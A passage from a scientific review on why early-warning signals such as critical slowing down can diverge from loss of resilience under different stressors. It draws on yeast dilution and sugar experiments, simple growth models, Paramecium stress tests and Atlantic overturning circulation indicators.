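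A related problem arises in systems with memory, where past states as well as the present one influence what happens next. Khalighi, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Memory reshapes stability landscapes*, added memory to 1,000 one-variable models with randomly chosen parameters. Memory generally slowed recovery, but it also meant that a larger temporary change in conditions was needed to tip the system into its other state. Slow recovery would then accompany greater tolerance of stress, the opposite of the relationship that warning signals rely on. Memory here is a property of the system and not a driver, so the result is not direct evidence about dilution or sucrose. However, it suggests that a stability–resilience curve measured in one system may not apply to another with a longer memory.

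*Computing resilience measures in dynamical systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2026) presents software that tracks many resilience measures at once as a model parameter changes. At each parameter value, the software starts the model from many random states (100,000 in the paper's examples) and records which stable regime each run reaches and how long that takes. Two of its measures are natural extensions of yeast resilience. The minimal critical shock is the smallest displacement from which the system fails to return, and basin stability is the probability that it returns after a random displacement from a chosen range.

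They tried it on a model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water northwards, and on a predator–prey model. As the parameter changes, the predator–prey system first loses its steady state and begins to oscillate. Later, the oscillation disappears and at least one species dies out.

| Measure | Atlantic circulation, before collapse | Predator and prey, before oscillation begins | Predator and prey, before final collapse |
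|---|---|---|---|
| Return time after a small disturbance | rises | rises | does not apply |
| Minimal critical shock | falls | little change | little change |
| Basin stability | falls to zero | falls | falls, then drops suddenly |
| Median time to return from a random state | rises | rises | little change |

In the circulation model the measures broadly agree, and any of the first three would serve as a common scale. In the predator–prey model, recovery slows before the oscillation begins, but the minimal critical shock hardly changes, so by that measure there would be almost no loss of resilience at which to compare two drivers. Basin stability falls but is still well above zero at the final collapse, and Morr and colleagues conclude that it does not reliably indicate that collapse. In their third model, a simplified atmosphere, basin stability even rises before a chaotic regime disappears.

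Basin stability also depends on the range of displacements the researcher chooses, and mapping the basin's boundary quickly becomes impractical in systems with many variables because the number of starting states needed grows exponentially. Morr and colleagues changed only one parameter in each model, so their examples show that measures of resilience can disagree, but don't test whether the driver matters. But their software can follow any path through a model's parameters, so a researcher could drive the same model to collapse in two ways and check whether the drivers rank the same under different measures of resilience.

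## Calculating the signal for one driver and for two at once

For the same loss of resilience, rising dilution slowed the yeast's recovery more than sugar shortage did. A simple growth model shows how such a difference can arise and what may happen when two drivers change together. Dai and colleagues simulated the two-driver case but did not test it with live yeast.

### Close to the fold

The smallest model of a fold is

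dx/dt = μ − ax²

Here x is the density, counted from the point where the stable and unstable states will meet, and μ is the driver's remaining distance from the fold. The coefficient a sets how sharply the growth curve bends. (In Scheffer and colleagues' model, a stood for the stable state. Here it is a curvature.) The rate of change is zero at x = √(μ/a), which is the stable state, and at x = −√(μ/a), which is the unstable one. Resilience is the gap between them:

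r = 2√(μ/a)

The slope of μ − ax² at the stable state is −2√(aμ), so a small displacement dies away at the rate

λ = 2√(aμ)

Dividing one by the other gives λ = ar. Stability and resilience fall together, in strict proportion, and a is the constant of proportionality.

The equation covers every fold. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023) derives it by expanding an arbitrary rate of change around the point where the two states merge. Both the rate and its slope are zero there, so the lowest-order terms left are a constant that depends on the driver and a squared term whose coefficient is half the curvature.

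Textbook treatments usually set a to 1, as does *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026). This is harmless for a single driver, because a change of units for x removes the coefficient. But the coefficient matters when comparing two drivers with x in the same units, such as cells per microlitre, because they can bring the same population to a fold at different densities and with different curvatures. If a is twice as large for one driver, the population recovers twice as fast under that driver at the same resilience, and its fluctuations give less warning.

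*Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) has an example that fits the proportional rule. Between two settings, the recovery time of a warm state roughly doubles, while its distance from the edge state (the counterpart of the unstable threshold in a system with many variables) halves. The paper still treats recovery time and distance as answers to separate questions, one about recovery and one about escape, which is safer. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) points out that the scaling holds only near the bifurcation, even in a system with one variable. The range over which it holds depends on the system, so the calculation for yeast requires a model of yeast.

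### One day in the life of a model culture

The model that Dai and colleagues used has two phases of growth. A sparse culture grows slowly at a constant rate. Once it reaches a density N_c, it grows faster at first and then slows down as it fills the medium:

dN/dt = γ_low N, while N is below N_c

dN/dt = γ_high N(1 − N/K), from N_c upwards

The published values are 0.3 per hour for γ_low, 0.4 per hour for γ_high, 276 cells per microlitre for N_c and 176,000 for the carrying capacity K. The cells do not grow for the first 2.97 hours after each transfer, which leaves 20.03 of the day's 23 hours for growth. All numerical results below are new calculations from these equations, not figures from the paper.

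At a dilution factor of 600, the stable density is about 139,000 cells per microlitre. Dilution cuts this to 232. After the lag, the culture spends 35 minutes in the slow phase and then grows for 19.4 hours. It ends the day back at 139,000, or 79% of the carrying capacity.

Now suppose that the culture is 1% too sparse. It needs an extra 0.01/γ_low hours, which is two minutes, to reach N_c. From there it follows the same growth curve two minutes late. At the end of the day a culture is growing at γ_high(1 − n_s/K) per hour, where n_s is the stable density, so two minutes' delay costs it about 0.28% of its density. The deficit has shrunk from 1% to 0.28%. In general, the share of a small deviation that is left after one day is

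ρ = (γ_high/γ_low)(1 − n_s/K)

and the recovery rate is λ = −ln ρ. This shortcut holds as long as dilution takes the stable population below N_c, which it does in every case here.

With the two growth rates constant, stability therefore depends only on how full the medium is at the end of the day. A nearly full culture hardly grows in its last hours, so a late start has little effect on its final density, whereas a half-full culture is still growing quickly when the day ends and carries most of its deficit into the next day. At a density of K/4, the formula gives ρ = 1, so the recovery rate is zero and the population is at the fold.

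With the listed values, the model reaches its fold at a dilution factor of about 1,170, whereas the real cultures collapsed at about 1,600. A dilution factor of 1,000 is therefore closer to collapse in the model than in the laboratory. Because growth is exponential, raising both growth rates by 5% would move the model's fold to about 1,600, so the mismatch is less serious than it looks. In 2012, Dai and colleagues fitted a model of this form to their measured equilibria, with parameters close to those they had measured independently. The model is a reasonable guide to how each driver works, but its numbers should not be read as predictions for a given well on the plate.

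### Three routes to the same resilience

Each calculation starts at a dilution factor of 600 and a carrying capacity K of 176,000, then worsens one parameter until resilience has dropped from 138,000 to about 79,500 cells per microlitre. Raising the dilution factor to 1,000 does this, as does cutting K to 108,000, which again represents sugar shortage. Dai and colleagues also simulated a fall in γ_low separately, to capture the slower growth of sparse cultures. Lowering γ_low to 0.192 per hour reduces resilience by about the same amount.

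| | Start | Dilution factor 1,000 | Carrying capacity 108,000 | Low-density growth 0.192 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable density, cells/μl | 139,000 | 92,000 | 80,800 | 130,900 |
| Unstable density, cells/μl | 1,300 | 12,500 | 1,300 | 51,100 |
| Resilience, cells/μl | 138,000 | 79,500 | 79,400 | 79,800 |
| Share of carrying capacity in use | 79% | 52% | 75% | 74% |
| Recovery rate, per day | 1.27 | 0.45 | 1.09 | 0.63 |
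| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

Extra dilution leaves the culture with too few cells to fill the medium by the end of the day, so recovery is much slower. A lower carrying capacity reduces the population along with the medium's limit, so the culture still ends the day about three-quarters full and recovers almost as fast as before, although it has lost over 40% of its resilience. Slower growth at low density barely changes the stable density, but it narrows the gap between that density and the threshold by raising the threshold from 1,300 to 51,100. Each deficit also keeps the culture in the slow phase for longer. A real sugar shortage probably combines the last two effects, which would put it between them. That agrees with the measured order of the curves, in which dilution reduced stability the most.

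The same formula gives the slope near the fold. There the stable density is approximately K/4 + r/2, and putting this into the expression for ρ gives

λ ≈ 2r/(3K)

The constant a from the fold equation is therefore 2/(3K) in the yeast model, with K taken at the fold. On the dilution route, K is still 176,000 when the population collapses. On the carrying-capacity route, K has to fall to about 11,500 before it collapses. For the same remaining resilience, the population therefore recovers about 15 times faster near the end of the carrying-capacity route. When it can survive a loss of only 1,000 cells per microlitre, it recovers at about 0.06 per day on the carrying-capacity route and 0.004 per day on the dilution route.

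These slopes largely determine the shapes of the two routes on the stability–resilience graph. The dilution curve is convex because it leaves the origin at a shallow angle and has to steepen to reach the shared starting point, whereas the carrying-capacity curve is concave because it leaves steeply and has to flatten. The proportional rule fails quite close to the origin. At a dilution factor of 1,000, it predicts a recovery rate of 0.30 per day, while the model gives 0.45. At 600, it predicts 0.52 instead of 1.27.

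### The size of the shocks

The autocorrelation in these calculations is simply ρ, whatever the daily shocks are like. The CV needs more information, because it depends on how large the shocks are compared with the mean. If σ is the standard deviation of one day's shock, then

CV = (σ/n_s)/√(1 − ρ²)

If shocks scale with density, as when every culture randomly gains or loses a few per cent at the end of each day, the ratio σ/n_s is constant and the CV rises only because recovery slows. If shocks instead add or remove a fixed number of cells, σ stays the same while the mean falls, which also raises the CV. Shocks can also come from errors in the dilution. If a pipette transfers 2% too little, a full day of growth removes part of the deficit before the next reading. As recovery slows, growth removes less of the deficit, so new errors are larger at the next reading and old ones last longer.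 The formula for this case has an extra factor of ρ.

| Rise in the CV from the starting condition | Dilution factor 1,000 | Carrying capacity 108,000 | Low-density growth 0.192 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks proportional to density | 24% | 2% | 13% |
| Shocks of a fixed number of cells | 88% | 75% | 20% |
| Proportional errors in the dilution | 182% | 22% | 116% |

With proportional shocks, the CV gives a visible warning under dilution and practically none when the carrying capacity falls. With fixed shocks, this difference nearly disappears, mainly because cutting the carrying capacity lowers the mean by 42%. That alone would raise the CV by 72%, close to the full rise of 75%. The rise is therefore not evidence of critical slowing down, even though the population had lost resilience. The standard deviation still separates the two drivers with fixed shocks, rising by 24% under dilution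 and by 2% under the lower carrying capacity.

The 2012 measurements roughly indicate which kind of shock the yeast experienced. Near the fold, the cultures reached an autocorrelation time of a week, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.87. At that value the fluctuations are twice the size of a single day's shock, compared with 1.0 to 1.3 times under mild dilution. Slowing down would therefore have roughly doubled the CV if the shocks had shrunk in proportion to the mean, but Dai and colleagues found that it rose more than fourfold. The shocks evidently did not shrink that much, so either they had a more or less fixed size or dilution errors played a large part. The second explanation is attractive because it also allows a wide gap between dilution and sugar shortage, but it remains a guess because, as far as the two papers show, no one has published a breakdown of the noise in these cultures.

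Variation unrelated to recovery weakens the signal further. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen considered an observer who measures a mixture of the quantity that is slowing down and an unrelated, steady fluctuation. The variance of the mixture still grows without limit at the fold, but the steady part makes the rise harder to detect until later, and an observer who ignores it will think the tipping point is farther away than it is. In the yeast model, if half of the starting variance were unrelated to recovery, the 24% rise under dilution would shrink to 13% and the 2% rise to 1%. The choice of variable can matter even more. In their model of a system with inertia, the variance of the position diverges near the fold, while the variance of the velocity does not change.

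### Easing one driver while the other worsens

So far only one parameter has changed at a time, and each change lowered both stability and resilience. Dai and colleagues also simulated a population whose dilution factor fell from 1,000 to 600 while its carrying capacity fell from 176,000 to 52,800. Fewer cells die each day, but the medium can support far fewer cells. Dai and colleagues compare this to a wildlife population whose habitat continues to break up while people kill fewer of the animals.

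The simulation moved through 20 conditions in equal steps. Its two ends and a midpoint look like this.

| | Start | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution factor | 1,000 | 800 | 600 |
| Carrying capacity, cells/μl | 176,000 | 114,400 | 52,800 |
| Stable density, cells/μl | 92,000 | 70,000 | 35,300 |
| Unstable density, cells/μl | 12,500 | 4,600 | 1,400 |
| Resilience, cells/μl | 79,500 | 65,400 | 33,900 |
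| Recovery rate, per day | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Resilience falls by 57% while the recovery rate nearly doubles. The autocorrelation drops steadily, so anyone using it to measure resilience would conclude that the population was getting safer. The population at the start would survive a sudden loss of 50,000 cells per microlitre, but by the end the whole population is smaller than that.

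The CV also falls, by 14% if the shocks are proportional to density and by 40% if they come from dilution errors. If the shocks have a fixed size, it rises by 124%, because the mean density has fallen by 62%. The reversal is therefore reliable for autocorrelation but not for the CV, whose change in the model depends on the type of noise assumed. The falling density is itself a warning that requires no theory of slowing down. Dai and colleagues recommend looking for properties that change in one direction as conditions worsen, and give population size as an example for some kinds of transition.

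### Why the two can part company

Each environment can be plotted as a point, with the dilution factor on one axis and the carrying capacity on the other. One set of contour lines joins environments with equal resilience, and another joins environments with equal stability. In the yeast model the two sets cross, so some combinations of changes lower one property and raise the other, which would be impossible if the lines coincided.

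If the dilution factor falls from the simulation's starting value of 1,000 to 600, resilience stays at its starting level when the carrying capacity is about 108,000. Stability stays at its starting level when the carrying capacity is about 22,000, because the culture can fill even a poor medium when it is diluted so much less. At any carrying capacity between these two values, the population ends up with less resilience and more stability than it began with. The simulated end point of 52,800 is well inside this range. Above 108,000 both properties improve, and below 22,000 both get worse.

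For small changes the condition can be put more compactly. Write E for the combined change in the drivers, and ∇r and ∇λ for the directions on the map in which resilience and stability increase fastest. The signal fades as resilience falls when

∇r · E < 0 and ∇λ · E > 0

Close to the fold, λ is proportional to r, so the two sets of contours become nearly parallel and few combinations of changes meet both conditions. Farther away, more combinations do. The reversal cannot happen in this model when both drivers worsen, because each of them lowers both properties, so one driver has to ease.

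Dai and colleagues add a toy model that reduces the matter to two parameters. The landscape in which the ball rolls is a cubic curve,

V(x) = αx³ − βx²

and the system moves downhill at the rate dx/dt = 2βx − 3αx². The unstable state is at zero and the stable one at 2β/(3α), so

resilience = 2β/(3α)

stability = 2β

Doubling α halves resilience but leaves stability unchanged. The height of the ridge above the valley floor, 4β³/(27α²), falls to a quarter of its original value. If β also rises by 20%, the reversal occurs again, with resilience down by 40% and recovery 20% faster.

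The parameter α only stretches or shrinks the scale of x. If we measure the system by y = αx instead, the equation becomes dy/dt = 2βy − 3y², which does not contain α. Resilience is a distance on the x scale, so it changes with α, whereas stability is a rate per unit of time, so it does not. The carrying capacity K in the yeast model behaves largely like α. Cutting K does lower the recovery rate slightly, because N_c and the dilution factor are not rescaled with it.

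The cubic model has a transcritical bifurcation at β = 0, where its two states meet and exchange stability, rather than a fold, where they would vanish. According to the survey *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025), the recovery rate falls with the square root of the distance to a fold, but in direct proportion to the distance to a transcritical bifurcation. The toy model illustrates how the two properties can separate, but it should not be used to estimate how a yeast population approaches collapse.

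The algebra doesn't require two drivers either. A single driver might affect both α and β, and Dai and colleagues accept that it could in principle remove resilience without reducing stability, although they did not see this in yeast. They cite an earlier toy model in which stability stays constant as resilience falls to zero. *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (2017) gives a related example of three systems that look identical by any measure based on small displacements near equilibrium, but differ in the disturbances they can sustain.

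Other researchers have used the effect itself as a warning signal. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019) discuss "critical speeding up" alongside slowing down, for systems that switch states without the usual slowing. Rocha (2021) explains in *Ecosystems are showing symptoms of resilience loss* that slowing down is sensitive to a valley becoming shallower, and speeding up to a valley becoming narrower. In a narrow valley with steep sides, excursions are short and the system returns quickly, so variance and autocorrelation both fall.

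If both patterns count as warnings, a real improvement can be mistaken for one, because it also lowers variance and autocorrelation. Rocha looked for unusually large changes in either direction in satellite records of plant and plankton productivity. Variance and autocorrelation seldom rose or fell together, which he attributes to several drivers acting at once, citing the yeast work. The yeast model can produce this disagreement: under fixed-size shocks, the CV rises while the autocorrelation falls. But Rocha's data cannot confirm his explanation, because he had no independent record of which ecosystems were losing resilience.

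### Which danger grows

The claim that the signal fades as danger grows depends on measuring resilience as a number of cells. The largest share of the population that can be lost without collapse rises from 86% to 96% during the simulated change. By that measure the population becomes safer, and its faster recovery correctly indicates this.

Other end points would give the same result, because stability and the survivable share both depend on a single combination of dilution factor and carrying capacity (K), roughly K divided by the fourth power of the dilution factor. Their contours therefore never cross under these two drivers. This rule does not hold for a driver that slows growth at low density. At a recovery rate of 0.63 per day, a population under extra dilution could survive losing 93% of its cells, but one with slower low-density growth could survive losing only 61%.

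In Dai and colleagues' simulation, the population ends up able to withstand a larger proportional worsening of either driver alone than it could at the start. The dilution factor would have to rise by 17% to collapse the population at the start and by 44% at the end. The carrying capacity would have to fall by 46% at the start and by 78% at the end. Dai and colleagues describe the population as approaching a fold, which is correct when resilience is measured in cells.

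Whether small repeated shocks become more dangerous to the population depends on how their size changes with density. The barrier, which scales as stability times resilience squared, falls by about 67% during the change. If the shocks have a fixed size, the population is in more danger from them, and the CV gives warning by more than doubling. If the shocks scale with density, their variance falls by 85%, so the barrier more than doubles relative to the noise. The CV fades in that case because the population has become safer from these shocks.

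The reversal is most misleading when ordinary fluctuations are proportional to population size and the rare disaster is not. This might be true of a fishery where weather changes the stock by a certain percentage each year and the quota is a fixed tonnage. The recorded fluctuations would then shrink while the stock lost its ability to withstand one excessive catch.

This reversal was seen only in simulation. In the experiments, Dai and colleagues measured separate populations under fixed conditions and found pairs of conditions in which populations in the first had higher resilience but lower stability than those in the second. These pairs make the reversal plausible, because a population moved from the first condition to the second should lose resilience and gain stability. Dai and colleagues did not move a population between such conditions or track the signals during the change.

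The researchers could run this experiment with the methods they already had. They could let cultures settle under heavy dilution with 2% sucrose, then lower the dilution and the sucrose together in steps, letting the cultures settle at each step. In the model, autocorrelation drops only from 0.64 to 0.44. With 50 cultures, a single pair of days at each end would estimate this difference with a standard error of about 0.14, so the researchers would have to average over several days, as they did in the earlier fixed-condition work. They should also record the mean and the standard deviation separately, since the CV alone could rise, fall or stay level depending on the noise.

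## Tests with other stressors, organisms and climate models

Several groups have pushed other systems towards collapse with more than one stressor, but none compared warning signals at equal loss of resilience, as Dai and colleagues did with yeast. These groups' results can therefore show that a warning differs between stressors, but seldom why. The stability–resilience relation may differ, but one stress may also arrive faster than another, lead to a different kind of transition, or act on an unmeasured part of the system.

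### Copper and predators in *Paramecium*

Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, studied *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled pond organism with a generation time of about 23 hours. They set up ten small dishes for a pollutant, ten for a predator and ten as controls, and let the populations grow for two weeks. They then added increasing amounts of copper sulphate to the pollution dishes daily for ten days, starting at 5% of a lethal concentration. They added five flatworms to each predator dish all at once. Every three hours a robotic camera filmed each dish for 12 seconds, and software counted the cells and measured their length and swimming speed.

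Under copper, the cells swam more slowly than those in the controls from 2.1 generations before collapse, which the researchers defined as a fall below 10% of the population's earlier size. Body length differed from the controls from 1.3 generations before collapse, the CV of abundance from 1.13, and abundance itself from only about half a generation. The change in swimming speed was therefore detectable about a day earlier than the change in the CV.

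The predators produced no such sequence. Abundance began to fall as soon as the flatworms were added and was clearly below the controls after 72 hours, about when swimming speed gave the first sign under copper (73 hours). Speed and length showed no clear trend. The CV rose above the controls, but the population was already shrinking, so the falling mean may explain the rise.

The difference has a plausible biological explanation. Copper interferes with feeding, so the cells run short of energy, slow down, shrink and eventually stop dividing, whereas a flatworm eats a healthy cell whole. In other experiments, *Paramecium* responded to predators by swimming more slowly and becoming rounder, but Cerini and colleagues suspect that five flatworms in a small dish left too little time or space for a response to show.

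However, the copper built up over days and the predatory flatworms arrived all at once, so the difference in results could come from the kind of stress or from its timing. Cerini and colleagues had expected the sequence only under gradual stress, and they acknowledge that timing may explain the contrast. Adding one treatment with a single large dose of copper and another with flatworms introduced one at a time would help separate the two explanations. If speed and length still did not change when predation increased gradually, the kind of stress would be the better explanation.

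The exact timing of the changes under copper is also less certain than their broad order. A second statistical method put the changes in speed and length only eight hours apart, with heavily overlapping uncertainty ranges, although both still came well before the change in abundance. The researchers tested the CV as one of three abundance signals and warn against relying on it alone. They also excluded a control population that collapsed for unknown reasons and two predator populations that survived, which reduced the total from 30 to 27. Excluding the survivors makes sense when timing signals against a collapse, but the predator results therefore cannot show how often the same signals appear in populations that survive.

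### Heat, salt and antibiotics

Ordway, King and colleagues' *Phase transition behaviour in yeast and bacterial populations under stress* (2020) again studied budding yeast, but grown on glucose. The researchers grew cultures for eight days, either at 37 to 44 °C or at 30 °C with 57 to 104.5 grams of salt per litre, and counted how many times each culture doubled per day. They averaged the counts from the last three days, when growth had mostly settled.

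Heat caused the yeast cultures to fail abruptly. They recovered quickly at up to 39 °C, only after a long delay between 39.5 and 40.5 °C, and not at all above that. Replicates differed most near this failure, which Ordway and colleagues place at about 39.5 °C. Under salt, growth declined gradually until it stopped, with little variation between replicates and no identifiable tipping point. One proposed explanation is that heat destroys one or a few essential enzymes within a narrow temperature range, whereas yeast has several ways of coping with salt.

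Small temperature differences between water baths could explain the variation near 39.5 °C that resembles a warning signal, because they produce large differences in growth where growth drops steeply with temperature. If growth fell by four doublings a day over one degree, a bath that was 0.2 degrees too warm would reduce its culture's growth by 0.8 doublings a day. Some conditions may also have had as few as three replicates, and a standard deviation estimated from three values has a standard error of roughly half its size. The result is good evidence that heat and salt cause different patterns of decline, but weak evidence that one of them gives more warning.

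Dai and colleagues' sucrose-fed yeast approached a fold at salt concentrations of up to 300 millimolar, or about 17.5 grams per litre. Ordway and colleagues used three to six times as much salt and found no fold. They attribute the difference from the earlier yeast work to the food. Cells fed on glucose do not depend on their neighbours, so there is no Allee effect and no threshold, and salt only slows each cell's growth.

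The experiments also differed in how the cultures were diluted. Dai and colleagues kept the dilution factor at 500, so a culture had to double about nine times a day or shrink. Ordway and colleagues diluted each culture back to the same starting density and didn't dilute it if it had hardly grown, so a slow-growing culture lost fewer cells and had no minimum growth rate to meet. Even sucrose-fed yeast might not have collapsed under that routine. The effect of salt depends on the feedbacks in the culture, including those created by the dilution method. Growing glucose-fed yeast in salt with a constant dilution factor would show how much of the contrast is due to the food.

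Ordway and colleagues also exposed the bacterium *Escherichia coli* to ten antibiotics, each at 40 concentrations. Growth dropped sharply with ciprofloxacin, streptomycin and kanamycin, and gradually with chloramphenicol and spectinomycin. The drug's target did not predict whether the drop was sharp or gradual, since kanamycin and spectinomycin act on the same part of the cell's protein-making machinery. The researchers measured growth after a single day, but they note that critical behaviour is visible only once a system has settled.

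### An Atlantic warning developed under fresh water

In the Atlantic overturning circulation, warm, salty water flows north, cools, sinks and returns south at depth. The salt helps it sink. If the circulation weakens, less salt arrives, the surface water becomes lighter and the circulation weakens further. Climate modellers can start this feedback by adding fresh water to the North Atlantic or by warming the climate, so the circulation is useful for testing whether an early-warning signal that works for one driver also works for another.

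Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, used fresh water as the stressor on the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC). In a detailed climate model, they increased the flow of added fresh water very slowly, from zero to 0.66 sverdrups over 2,200 years (one sverdrup is a million cubic metres per second). The circulation reached its tipping point in year 1758, when the added flow was about 0.525 sverdrups. Over the following century, the circulation weakened from about 10 sverdrups to 2.

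Their indicator is the amount of fresh water that the overturning carries into the Atlantic across latitude 34° south. A negative value means that the overturning brings in salt. As the researchers added fresh water in the north, the overturning had to import more salt to balance it, so the indicator became more negative. Eventually the circulation grew too weak to import enough salt, and the indicator rose back towards zero. The indicator reached its minimum about 25 years before the tipping point, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 41 years.

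This short warning would be even shorter in practice, because the researchers had to average over at least 35 years to locate the minimum reliably. Someone monitoring the real ocean could not recognise it as it happened. They suggest extrapolating the trend to predict when the minimum will come, which failed with 100 years of data but worked with nearly 200.

The indicator's physical basis still made it more dependable than the usual statistics. The variance and autocorrelation of the circulation's strength fell overall before the tipping point, although a warning would be a rise in both. The variance of the freshwater transport did rise. Van Westen and colleagues described their analysis as independent of "precise forcing details".

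### Why the indicator did not carry over to warming

The same group later qualified that claim. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) state that the freshwater transport is a suitable indicator only when the ocean is close to equilibrium. The indicator reflects the salinity difference between the northern and southern Atlantic, which takes centuries to adjust. At today's pace of warming, the circulation can begin to collapse before the salinity at 34° south has adjusted.

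Fresh water and warming also start the collapse differently. In van Westen, Vanderborght and colleagues' *Substantial Risk of 21st Century AMOC Tipping even under Moderate Climate Change* (2024), salinity changes alone destabilised the circulation when the researchers added fresh water. Under warming, the surface ocean first lost less heat to the air, which kept the water light, and the salt feedback took over once the circulation had begun to weaken. An indicator based on salt transport therefore misses the early part of a collapse started by warming.

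In 2025 van Westen, Vanderborght and colleagues proposed a different indicator in *Physics-Based Indicators for the Onset of an AMOC Collapse Under Climate Change*. Börner, von der Heydt and colleagues (2026), in *Critical ocean physics on the edge of AMOC instability*, describe it as the net surface buoyancy flux over part of the North Atlantic. Cooling and evaporation remove buoyancy by making surface water denser, while warming, rain and meltwater add buoyancy by making it lighter. While the net flux is negative, the surface supplies dense water that can sink. A change to positive marks the start of a collapse. According to Börner and colleagues, the indicator worked under slow additions of fresh water, sudden pulses of fresh water and human-caused climate change.

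The flux is informative under both added fresh water and warming, probably because it combines the effects of heat and fresh water on density, and either can stop the water from sinking. In the slow freshwater simulation, fresh water accounted for 47% of the rise in the flux by the time the added flow had reached 0.45 sverdrups, and heat accounted for the rest. Under warming, nearly all of the rise came from heat.

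Two of the 2024 warming simulations show the advantage over watching the circulation's strength alone. Both followed the same moderate emissions scenario but had different constant amounts of added fresh water.

| | 0.18 sverdrups added | 0.45 sverdrups added |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening by 2090–2100 | 6.1 sverdrups (36%) | 3.9 sverdrups (31%) |
| Surface buoyancy flux in 2100 | negative | positive |
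| Later outcome | recovers | collapses after 2150 |

The circulation that had weakened more was the one that recovered. The sign of the buoyancy flux separated the two cases at least 50 years before the full collapse, although the collapse had probably already begun by then. This newer indicator is therefore better at recognising the start of a collapse than at predicting one far in advance.

Börner and colleagues tested the physical basis of the buoyancy flux indicator by computing the edge state between recovery and collapse in an ocean model. The flux stayed close to zero at the edge state, became negative as the circulation recovered and became positive as it collapsed. The freshwater transport reached its minimum during recovery, so treating a minimum as a warning would have produced a false alarm in that setting. But they do not claim that zero is an exact boundary, because the value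 depends on which part of the ocean is included, and a temporary positive flux need not lead to an irreversible collapse. Their model also had a prescribed atmosphere and fixed sea ice. More generally, this evidence comes mostly from one research group and one family of models, so a test by another group with a different model would be very useful.

### How fast the stress arrives

Cerini and colleagues cite work by Clements and Ozgul suggesting that intense stress can prevent useful prediction when it arrives quickly. The simplest reason is that there are fewer measurements before the collapse. Fluctuations also need time to grow, so prediction can fail even with perfect measurements.

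In the first-order autoregressive process used for the yeast, each day's variance is ρ² times the previous day's, plus σ² from the new shocks. A population that has settled at ρ = 0.28 has a variance of about 1.1σ². If its environment suddenly worsens so that ρ becomes 0.95, the variance eventually reaches 10.3σ², but it is only 3.5σ² after three days and 7.0σ² after ten. If the driver carried the population past the fold within those three days, most of the rise in variance would not appear. The variance takes longer to reach its new level the closer the system is to the fold, so a fast driver removes most of the signal there, where it should be strongest.

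How fast the driver changes can also determine whether a collapse occurs. In their 2026 study, van Westen and colleagues raised carbon dioxide from its preindustrial level to about four times that at three different rates, while keeping the added fresh water at 0.45 sverdrups.

| Rise in CO₂, parts per million per year | Length of simulation | Outcome | Warming at the start of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
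| 0.5 | 1,750 years | circulation stays strong up to 5.5 °C | none |
| 2.5 | 350 years | collapse | 2.0 °C |
| 5.0 | 175 years | collapse | 2.0 °C |

The driver was the same in all three cases. Under slow warming, evaporation made the Atlantic saltier and sea ice retreated, and both helped keep northern surface water dense. The deep water also had time to become lighter with the surface. Under faster warming, the surface became lighter too quickly, which closed the route by which water sinks. The observed rise in carbon dioxide is about 2.6 parts per million per year, close to the rate in the middle case.

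Van Westen and colleagues call this rate-induced tipping, in which the system fails to keep up with a stable state that still exists. It need not involve a fold, so there is no reason to expect critical slowing down beforehand. The buoyancy flux did change sign in both fast simulations and became more negative in the slow one. The researchers leave open whether enough warming would eventually lead to a fold. The added fresh water corrects for biases in the model, so the 2 °C figure should not be read as a forecast.

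Speed could account for the whole difference between copper and predators in *Paramecium*, but not for the yeast result at fixed conditions.

### What kind of transition follows

Two stressors may also give different warnings because they lead to different kinds of transition. Salt led to a fold bifurcation in sucrose-fed yeast and to a gradual decline in glucose-fed yeast. Cerini and colleagues expected their *Paramecium* populations to go through a transcritical bifurcation, in which the population shrinks smoothly to zero. They caution that the collapse may have been a kind that the usual signals cannot detect.

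The type of transition affects how soon recovery slows as the driver approaches the threshold. If the square-root rule for folds and the proportional rule for transcritical bifurcations held from the starting point, then with a quarter of the distance to the threshold left, the recovery rate would be half its original value for a fold but a quarter for a transcritical bifurcation. Comparing two stressors without knowing which transition each one leads to could therefore make a difference between transitions look like an effect of the driver.

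Experimenters can start populations at many densities under each stressor, as Dai and colleagues did, to check for a threshold and hence a possible fold.

A shared kind of transition does not remove the effect of the driver, however. Take a population with no Allee effect that grows at a rate g when sparse, has a carrying capacity K and suffers extra deaths at a rate m:

dn/dt = gn(1 − n/K) − mn

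In a textbook model of logistic growth with added mortality, the stable density is K(1 − m/g) and the recovery rate is g − m, where g is the maximum growth rate, K is the carrying capacity and m is the added death rate. Raising m from 0.2g to 0.6g halves both. Halving K also halves the density but leaves the recovery rate unchanged. Killing more of the population would therefore produce critical slowing down, while shrinking its food supply would not, which is an extreme version of the contrast between dilution and sugar shortage in yeast. The dependence on the driver in yeast is therefore unlikely to be specific to fold bifurcations, although this inference rests on a model rather than a measurement.

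### Which part of the system one disturbs or measures

In a system with several variables, slow recovery near a tipping point usually affects one particular combination of them. A researcher who measures something else may see no warning. In 2013, Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos found ecological models in which a population collapses abruptly without the usual signals, and they named such cases "silent catastrophes".

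A prey species with a predator that eats only its adults shows how this can happen. Let A be the number of adult prey and P the number of predators, which multiply when they eat and die at a rate m:

dP/dt = (cA − m)P

At equilibrium cA = m, so the predators' growth depends only on how far the adult prey are from their equilibrium number. Write δA and δP for small deviations and P₀ for the equilibrium number of predators. Then

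d(δP)/dt = cP₀δA

Now suppose that the whole system, juveniles included, approaches a fold. In the pattern of deviations that fades most slowly, every variable shrinks at the same rate λ, so d(δP)/dt is also −λδP. Setting the two expressions equal gives

δA = −(λ/cP₀)δP

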